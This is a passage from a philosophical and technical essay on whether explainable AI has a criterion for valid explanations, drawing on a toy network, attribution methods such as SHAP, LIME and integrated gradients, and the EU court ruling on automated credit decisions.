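Páez proposes asking whether people understand AI systems instead of looking for a definition of explanation. Responding to Hempel, who had left understanding to psychology, Páez argues that it shows in what people can do. Drawing on the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, Páez holds that someone who understands a system can tell what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a desired change. Other signs of understanding include being able to repair, improve, profit from or game the system.

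Researchers can test such abilities without guessing what people are thinking, and Páez cites several experiments. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) showed people saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's classification. The maps gave them very limited help in predicting how the network would classify new images.

Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested separately whether participants could identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactuals, statements of what would have changed the advice, did no better on either task than people who saw no explanation. People who saw the system's rules became better at identifying the deciding factor but not at predicting new advice. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) also found that rules led to better understanding than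 counterfactuals did.

These experiments suggest that a standard can depend on listeners without being a matter of taste, because the participants' predictions were right or wrong regardless of how they felt about the explanations. Knowing a deciding factor also turned out to be different from being able to predict, so an explanation can succeed for one purpose and fail for another.

A person can pass a purely behavioural test without having the understanding it is meant to measure. On Ylikoski's view, it doesn't matter how a person produces the answers, as long as they are correct. Someone who has Llama 3's weights and enough hardware can say exactly which token the model would have scored highest for any altered prompt, just by running it. By this measure, the person understands Llama 3 very well. We could require people to answer without running the model, but we would then need a reason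 to forbid computers while allowing pen and paper. Tests of repair and improvement are harder to pass this way, because running the model does not show which weights to change.

### Explanations that are partly false

If the goal is understanding, an explanation may not have to be entirely accurate. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) treats explanations as acts of communication that convey information about causal patterns to a particular audience. People grasp an explanation if they accept it and can use its information, which takes more than an "aha!" feeling. A model is explainable to a stakeholder (a developer, a user or somebody affected by its decisions) if it comes with an explanation that enables that person to understand why it made a decision.

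Fleisher uses this account to defend the attribution method LIME. Critics call its results rationalisations, because the simple formula it fits works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent understanding. The ideal gas law is based on the false assumption that gas molecules do not attract one another, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the pattern the biologists are interested in.

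Network A provides an example of such an idealisation. If we vary the request (3, 1) slightly, x1 remains the larger number and the output equals x1. A method like LIME would therefore produce the formula y = x1, in which x2 has no influence. This formula is exactly right near (3, 1) but wrong for (1, 5), where it gives 1 and implies a refusal, while the network outputs 5 and the system approves.

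Fleisher names three benefits that help distinguish an idealisation from a plain mistake, and the formula has all three. It is simpler than the network. It flags x2 as something that did not matter here by setting its influence to zero. It also directs attention to the small changes that the person who made the request is most likely to consider. The paper that introduced LIME demonstrates the method on a classifier of wolves and huskies deliberately trained on pictures with snow behind every wolf. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the snow, so it would fail on other pictures.

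Fleisher acknowledges that a formula can have these benefits and still be wrong about the network. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails and have a more accurate equation to compare it with. Users of LIME often have no comparable guide to when its formulas fail, and LIME and SHAP can rank different features as the most important for the same decision. Fleisher recommends judging their results as we judge scientific models, by how well they predict, and concedes that successful uses may be rare at present. This standard is easier to apply to networks than to bats, since we can run a network on as many new inputs as we like and see where the simple formula fails.

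### Fixing the audience, the language and the purpose

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P. They call a model explainable if it has a representation that is accurate, uses a language the audience can understand, and meets the purpose.

Merry and colleagues test whether a model is inherently explainable by dividing it into parts and annotating each one. Each annotation gives a hypothesis about what the part does and evidence for it. Further annotations describe how combinations of parts work together, until one covers the whole model. The model is inherently explainable if every annotation of a part is valid, the annotations cover every part and combination, and the last one connects the model's inputs to its outputs. They present this only as a sufficient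 condition, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in some other way.

Network A passes if the audience knows some algebra. It would need three annotations: h1 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, or 0 if it does not; h2 and h3 together supply x2; and the output is the sum of these two values, which equals the larger input. The formulas and the two-case proof are the evidence.

Merry and colleagues apply their definition to several kinds of model. A linear regression with five variables meets it, because each coefficient gives the effect of one variable and the effects add up. Each coefficient is just as easy to annotate when there are 10,000 variables, but from the fact that 10,000 effects add up, most audiences would learn little more than that the model is linear. The larger model could still meet the definition if its variables fell into meaningful groups, such as laboratory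 values and medications.

Decision trees pass because each path is an if-then rule and exactly one path applies to any case. This seems too generous, because "exactly one of these 10,000 rules applies" is as uninformative as "these 10,000 effects add up". A large tree should therefore face the same objection as a large regression.

Their case against dense networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, is weaker. They consider a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units each and one output. Its 336 connections have about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets, and they conclude that finding the meaningful ones is intractable. But a large number of possibilities does not make a search hard. A list of 71 different numbers has even more possible orders, and anyone can sort it in a few minutes. Gross and colleagues also found meaningful structure in small transformers without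 trying every subset. The argument shows only that trying every subset would fail. And since the criterion is only a sufficient condition, a network that fails it could still have an explanation.

Merry and colleagues' most detailed case is PREDICT, a statistical model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has 12 predictors and three interactions between them. Merry and colleagues wrote 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups of predictors, and one for the whole model. In the annotation for age, they wrote that each additional year raises the risk by about 7 to 8 per cent, citing as evidence the model's coefficients, which correspond to increases of 7.8 per cent for women and 7.0 per cent for men.

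The annotation for smoking contains a mistake. Its hypothesis is that former smokers have a 15 to 25 per cent higher risk than people who never smoked, but the coefficients cited as evidence correspond to only 9 per cent for women and 8 per cent for men. Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with generative AI and checked them by hand, but missed this error. As published, their explanation of PREDICT therefore does not meet their own criterion, although correcting one line would fix it.

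Their mistake suggests that an explanation can be relative to an audience without being subjective. They were free to choose their audience, and they chose people with experience of predictive models. Given that choice, their claim about former smokers was wrong, and any reader could find the error by comparing two lines.

The definition's account of verifiability is less secure. It counts a claim as verifiable if there is a method for checking it that the intended audience accepts as adequate. But an audience might accept a poor method, which brings back the problem of the planets. Anyone who uses the definition should therefore keep the requirement that an explanation be accurate separate from the audience's beliefs about whether it is.

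By this definition, network A's trace is an explanation for an auditor who wants to check that the system followed its formulas, but a poor one for somebody who was refused and wants to know what to change.

### A refused phone contract

European judges had to decide a very similar question. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

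A Viennese court had to determine what further information the company owed CK, and it appointed an expert. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Together these would have come close to a trace of the calculation. The court then asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the regulation.

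The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court began with the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the regulation use words closer to "useful" or "relevant", others stress importance, and the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then turned to a neighbouring article, which requires companies to provide such information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

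The Court of Justice relied mainly on the purpose of the right. The GDPR allows people to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the operations does not excuse a company from explaining them.

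The judges also suggested that a national court could find it enough to state how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, network A's system refuses the request (1, −2), and the statement might be that the system would have approved the request if either number had been at least 2.

This suggestion fits badly with van der Waa and colleagues' experiment, in which counterfactuals improved neither of the two abilities measured. But CK needed to know what had counted against her so that she could dispute it, not to predict other people's credit scores, and she might learn this from one well-chosen counterfactual. She might still not know why that factor counted, which is Páez's objection to explanations of this kind.

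Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a short, friendly account that did not match the assessment behind the refusal. Besides requiring conciseness, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain how it had arrived at the actual result, including why that result differed from the one it had sent her. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how it used them. An idealised explanation of the kind Fleisher defends could meet this standard only if its simplifications did not misstate what the company had done.

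A company may object that a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when it would compromise business secrets, and the Court of Justice found the rule incompatible with the GDPR.

### What a statute can settle

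Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date.

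In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must give the specific principal reasons, usually no more than four, and may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. A 2016 French law on decisions by public bodies comes closer to requiring a trace. On request, citizens can learn which data an algorithm processed, which operations it carried out, and which parameters it applied to their case, including the parameters' weights where appropriate.

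These rules establish what an organisation owes to a particular group of people. They can't settle what an explanation is, since a parliament could change the rules without changing the concept. The Court of Justice found that a description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to meet the GDPR's requirements, but it did not deny that such a description is an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues could accept the whole judgment and say that it concerns which explanations people are entitled to.

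The judgment is better evidence against the claim that a standard tied to an audience must be arbitrary. The judges named the audience (the person affected) and the purpose (contesting the decision) and derived from them what a company has to provide. Some cases will be borderline. For example, the trace of network A describes every step but fits into five lines, so the judges' reason for rejecting such descriptions may not apply to it. But a bank that sent a rejected applicant 70 billion weights would clearly fail to meet the standard.

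Supervisory authorities have other needs, and the same regulation lets them demand from a company all the information they require for their work. An inspector who suspects, as CK had reason to, that a company's simple summary is false may need the formula, the data and every step of the calculation.

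## Does explainable AI have a criterion for a valid explanation?

An inspector who suspects that an explanation is false needs a way to tell valid explanations from invalid ones. Explainable AI had no such criterion when Lipton looked for one in the 2010s. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complained that many researchers declared their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton argued that either everybody accepted a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about interpretability had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton concluded from the literature that the term was ill-defined.

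Some researchers have since precisely defined concepts such as minimal sufficient reasons and causal abstraction. It is less clear whether these definitions have changed how most of the field works.

### How often do researchers define their goal?

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 XAI papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed.

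| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Claims to test whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Formally defines an objective of explanation | 11% |
| Includes a study with users | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the model's 12,340 answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. This uncertainty matters most for the low figures. If the model got one answer in ten wrong, it could have misclassified most of the 11 per cent of papers it counted as defining their objective, or missed about as many that do define it. We can be fairly confident that definitions are rare, but not of the exact share. The survey also recorded only whether papers claimed to test faithfulness, not whether the tests were good.

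Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and together they had used 16 different techniques. Eighteen said they had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1 per cent) did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

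In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications with automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, but found no standard way of using them. One difficulty they mention is that researchers have no correct explanations to compare with, because that would require knowing how the model reasons internally. We do know this for network A, so we can check whether that knowledge is enough to identify a correct explanation.

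### Two ways to divide the credit

The attribution method SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. As a baseline, an input that stands for having no information, we use (0, 0), for which network A outputs 0. We then switch the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their values in the request (3, 1), and record how much the output rises at each step. Since these rises can depend on which input we switch first, we average each input's rise over both orders.

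| Order | Output after each switch | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 0, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x2 first | 0, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients, another popular method, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the request. Each input's score is the distance it travels, multiplied by the average rate at which the output rises with it along the way:

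scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the request. Halfway along the line, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5. At every point after the start, x1 is larger than x2, so the output rises one for one with x1 and does not respond to x2. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 for x1 and 1 × 0 = 0 for x2.

Both pairs of scores add up to 3, the difference between the outputs for the request and the baseline. Both calculations are correct, but only one attributes any of that difference to x2.

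A different baseline, (0, 4), where the network outputs 4, gives a third answer. On the straight line from there to (3, 1), x2 is larger at first and brings the output down from 4 to 2. Then x1 becomes larger and brings the output back up to 3. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1 to x1 and −2 to x2. Shapley values happen to give the same scores with this baseline. The input x2 = 1 has now received scores of 0.5, 0 and −2 for the same output, although the network, the request and the trace stayed the same.

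We know exactly how the network works but still can't tell which score is right, because "how much did x2 contribute?" is not yet a definite question. The problem also arises with larger models. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) cite studies in which different attribution methods gave very different results, and conclude that the methods cannot all be measuring the same idea of importance.

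### When a score is no better than a guess

We might not mind which method a company uses if its scores reliably answered some practical question, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods offers no such guarantee. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

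- Complete: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. (This has nothing to do with whether an explanation leaves anything out.)
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at a baseline. A complete method can give an input the same score in two networks even when a small increase in that input raises one network's output and lowers the other's. Suppose a network with one input computes 2 × ReLU(x) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 2, then falls, reaching 3 at x = 3. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must give x = 3 a score of 3, because x is the only input.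 It must also give x = 3 a score of 3 in a network that simply outputs x, although raising x slightly would lower the first network's output and raise the second's.

The general proof works the same way. A complete score depends partly on the model's output at the baseline, and a flexible model can behave in any way there without changing how it behaves near the request. So for any behaviour near the request and any score, some model has both.

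The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes we are asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the model.

Suppose we use the scores to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises or that it falls as an input increases. The theorem implies that our worst-case chances of being right under each hypothesis add up to at most 1, which is also the total for a coin toss.

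This result concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked how well explanation methods could tell whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tables of data, more local methods, such as the plain gradient (the rate of change at the request itself), could do better. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

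In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's hazard ratio for patient survival, which measures how well the treatment works. But a score of zero does not establish that an input has no effect. Integrated gradients gave x2 a score of 0 for the request (3, 1), but raising x2 to 5 would raise the output to 5.

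Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then running the model on inputs altered to answer it. This supports the view that the trace is an explanation, since anyone who has the network can answer such a question directly, while someone who has only the attribution scores may do no better than random guessing. The person asking must still choose the question.

### Credit for cancelling noise

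*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, about what a model is meant to predict. Its simplest example has two inputs, X1 and X2, related by X1 = Y − X2, where Y is the quantity to be predicted and X2 is independent of Y.

We can picture Y as the weight of a parcel, X1 as the reading on a faulty scale, and X2 as the amount by which the scale reads too low. If the scale shows 3 kilograms and reads 1 kilogram too low, the parcel weighs 4 kilograms. The best possible model adds the two inputs, so both have a coefficient of 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Shapley values and integrated gradients both give the reading a score of 3 and the fault a score of 1, even though we can't learn anything about a parcel's weight from the fault alone.

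Haufe and colleagues call an input like X2 a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves the prediction only by removing noise from another input. For example, suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model may use age to correct for this. Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should satisfy the "statistical association property", under which an input may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the prediction target. Shapley values, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations do not guarantee this.

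Is the score of 1 for the scale's fault a mistake? The answer depends on which of three questions we are asking.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| If we enter a different number for X2 and leave X1 alone, does the output change? | Yes, by the same amount |
| If the scale's actual fault changes, does the output change? | No, because the reading changes by the opposite amount |
| If we learn only the size of the fault, do we learn anything about the parcel's weight? | No |

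The score correctly answers the first question, but it is a mistake to read it as an answer to the second or third. Haufe and colleagues show how easily this happens. A hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex in order to remove the influence of sex from another input, such as a biased test score. An auditor who sees this weight may still conclude that the model discriminates.

Common tests of faithfulness would not reveal this possibility to the auditor. Researchers often remove an input that has a high score and check whether the predictions get worse. Without X2, the prediction for the parcel drops from 4 kilograms to 3, so the attribution passes. The attribution correctly describes what the model uses, but passing the test is not evidence that X2 is informative about parcels.

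The problem affects simple models as much as complex ones, and it affects the trace too. Suppose X1 and X2 are the weights of two separate parcels and Y is the weight of the whole delivery. The best model again adds its inputs, and for parcels of 3 kilograms and 1 kilogram the trace is the same as before. But X2 is now part of the total being predicted, whereas before it corrected for a fault. To tell the cases apart, we need to know where the numbers come from, and no record of the computation contains that. Lipton similarly warns that in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age and weak immunity.

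Lundberg and Lee held that a simple model is its own best explanation. That may be true of how the model works, but the model doesn't explain why its predictions are right, since the two delivery models have the same two weights and their predictions are right for different reasons.

### A definition for each use

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start by asking the people concerned what they need to know, instead of designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. Researchers should then turn this need into a formal problem, design a method that solves it, and test the method both by mathematical analysis and on data with known correct answers. They should consider qualities such as robustness last.

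In the example, a method called Pattern meets their requirement. For a linear model, it measures how each input, taken alone, varies with the model's output. The output for the faulty scale equals the parcel's true weight, which does not vary with the fault, so X2 gets a score of 0. That score is right for a scientist who wants to know what is associated with weight, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to delete unused inputs, since the model fails without X2. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation. They also concede that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem captures what people wanted to know, and they recommend seeking consensus among experts from different fields.

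Bordt and colleagues clarify the standard by comparing attribution methods to averages. An average reduces a large set of data to a single number, and an attribution method reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers. Such a list has an interpretation, in their sense, only if it makes some intuitive idea precise and its relation to that idea is clear. Most attributions don't meet this standard, but counterfactual explanations do, because they show what would need to change for a different prediction.

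Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to show that a formula captures an intuitive idea. One is to show that several independent definitions of the idea are equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with definitions of what a machine can compute. Kelly and Chockler's proof that the causal and logical definitions of a sufficient reason coincide is a modest result of this type. The other way is to list properties that any definition of the idea should have, then prove that only one definition has them all. Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP this way. But the result is only as convincing as the list, and we have seen that the one definition with all the listed properties can still fail to show whether raising an input raises the output.

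On this view, the trace is also a statistic of a function, since it takes a network and an input and returns a list of numbers. Its interpretation is unusually clear, because it answers the question of which numbers the network computed. Bordt and colleagues would advise researchers to ask which questions people can answer with the trace, rather than argue over whether it is an "explanation". This advice is sensible for researchers, but it doesn't give a way to distinguish questions that ask for an explanation from those that ask for any other fact about a network, such as its error rate, which Bordt and colleagues count as a statistic of the same general kind.

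### The true causal model as the target

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that explainable AI has a single correct target, the structural causal model of the system in question. This model consists of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, together with the probabilities of the outside factors. Karimi sorts the field's aims into six questions: two about what generates the data, two about how the AI model turns inputs into outputs, and two about why it made a particular decision and what would have changed it.

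The parcel example shows why the idea is attractive. The parcel's weight and the scale's fault both affect the reading, and neither affects the other. Anyone who knows this causal model and the prediction model can work out all three answers in the table above, whereas an attribution is a single number, and people have to guess which question it answers.

Karimi proves two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. The second is that it is necessary, because any other causal model gives at least one wrong answer. But the second theorem follows almost immediately, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi defends the theorems as descriptions of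 an ideal that researchers try to approximate but can rarely access, like the best possible classifier in statistics.

For questions about a network, though, the ideal can be met. Karimi treats a deterministic network as a causal model whose variables are the layers and the output, with the input supplying the outside factors. The developers already have this model, since it consists of the weights and the operations. By Karimi's standard, network A's formulas therefore give accurate and complete answers to the questions about how it works and why it approved (3, 1), and Llama 3's weights do the same for Llama 3. This strongly supports the view that the trace is an explanation. Karimi adds that people cannot follow billions of low-level steps and need a more abstract causal model, in concepts that suit the audience. This is reasonable, but the theorems do not determine which abstraction to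 choose, and Karimi accepts that no single division into variables is correct for everyone.

The correct causal model is much harder to find for the world outside the network than for the network itself. Researchers often cannot tell from observations alone which of several causal models is right, and hidden common causes can lead them to the wrong one. Karimi accepts that correlational methods may be good enough for spotting patterns and biases, but wants approximate causal models where reliability matters.

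### Does explaining by proxy refute itself?

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider the field impossible to fix. They criticize the practice of explaining an opaque model to its users with a second, simpler model, known as a proxy. They claim that this practice leads to a paradox like the one Bertrand Russell found in set theory.

1. Suppose the proxy matches the original model completely and faithfully. The original is then interpretable, so it needed no proxy.
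2. Suppose the proxy does not match it completely and faithfully. The relation between the two is then opaque, so we need a third model to explain it.
3. If the third model is complete and faithful, it makes the others interpretable and the whole arrangement unnecessary. If it is not, we need a fourth model, and so on without end.

Explanation by proxy therefore either makes itself superfluous or never finishes.

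The argument is at most a dilemma, and both halves of it are weak. It is not a paradox like Russell's, in which the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself if and only if it does not. Assuming that a proxy is incomplete never leads to the conclusion that it is complete.

The first step overlooks that an explanation may have been needed even if it no longer is. "Take x2 and add the amount by which x1 exceeds it" matches network A step by step, but somebody who had checked every line of the trace without noticing this would have learned something from that description. The glossary by Afroogh and colleagues allows for models that are only temporarily opaque and for interpretability that people achieve, so a proxy that makes a model interpretable to people has succeeded.

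The second step assumes that every incomplete account needs another model to explain how it relates to the original. Near the input (3, 1), the proxy y = x1 gives the right output but leaves out x2. We can find where it fails by comparing it directly with the network. It is right whenever x1 is at least as large as x2. For a large network, we may only be able to measure how often a proxy agrees with it on new inputs, but the result is a percentage, not another opaque model.

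The evidence Afroogh and colleagues collect is more persuasive than their paradox. They cite a study by Julius Adebayo and co-authors in which some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced much the same picture after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. Such a picture cannot show what the network had learned. In an example from Cynthia Rudin, a method gave almost the same explanation for why a photograph of a dog might show a husky and why it might show a flute. These cases establish that particular methods fail. They also suggest that, at a minimum, an explanation of what a network has learned should change when we destroy what it has learned.

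Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test and certify an AI system's outputs instead of explaining them to users. They compare this to the painkiller acetaminophen, which people have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. They would continue research on how models work internally, as long as nobody presents its results as explanations of the world. Haufe and Karimi are among the paper's nearly 50 authors, although each has also published a plan for improving XAI.

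### Doing without a definition

The field may not need a criterion. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so we cannot judge whether a technical definition captures it. But people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and they can often pursue that aim directly. Researchers who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem rule out solutions that don't involve interpretation.

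Suppose the second number in a request to network A recorded a legally protected characteristic. An auditor could submit pairs of requests that differ only in that number, and would find that the system refuses (1, 1) and approves (1, 3). The auditor could report this without deciding what an explanation is. Bordt and colleagues agree that anyone interested in fairness should measure it rather than try to infer it from an attribution.

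Krishnan also separates the causes of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, reports Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked the reason for an answer and describes which neurons are firing. A perfect trace of the mammogram system would likewise not show a doctor whether to believe the result.

However, some people need the explanation itself. The customer CK had to know why the phone company had refused her before she could dispute the decision, and an audit for one kind of unfairness might not have told her. Auditors also have to know what to test for. Attributions can suggest what to test, as LIME did when it highlighted the snow behind the wolves, but Bordt and colleagues list as a common error the belief that such methods reliably detect misleading cues. Krishnan does not claim to make a decisive case for giving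 up the concept.

Others keep the concept but tie it to particular purposes. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, holds that the opacity of medical AI is a problem only insofar as it threatens whether a system works beyond the setting in which it was developed or whether doctors make good decisions with it. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, match kinds of explanation to applications. They say an accident investigator needs an "introspective" explanation, which comes from the process that made the decision. They accept a printout of all of a network's weights and activations as introspective, but consider it useless for all but the most trivial problems. For a household robot that has surprised its owner, they think a plausible story may be better than a true one. That goes too far if the question is whether an explanation is valid, since an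 inspector might object to a company's summary precisely because it is plausible but false.

This kind of pluralism isn't necessarily a weakness. Economists describe incomes with both the mean and the median, and they don't have to choose one as the valid summary because it is clear what each measures. XAI methods have similar clarity for a few narrow questions, such as which changes to an input would reverse a decision. They don't yet have it for the question most attribution methods try to answer, which inputs were important. XAI also has no general criterion for whether an answer to one of these questions is an explanation.

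Moshkovitz and colleagues argue against postponing definitions in XAI, even though deep learning worked long before anyone had a theory of it. They say that deep learning researchers could at least see their methods improve, because accuracy on new examples kept rising, and that XAI has no comparable measure of progress.

Many practitioners nevertheless find XAI methods useful. Of the 34 in the survey, 15 said the methods had helped them significantly and 11 said moderately. People who found the methods useful may have been more willing to take part, and in earlier research, some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. But the reports may well be true. For example, a developer can use a heat map to find a mislabelled batch of training images and confirm the fault by looking at the images, even if another method would have produced a different map.
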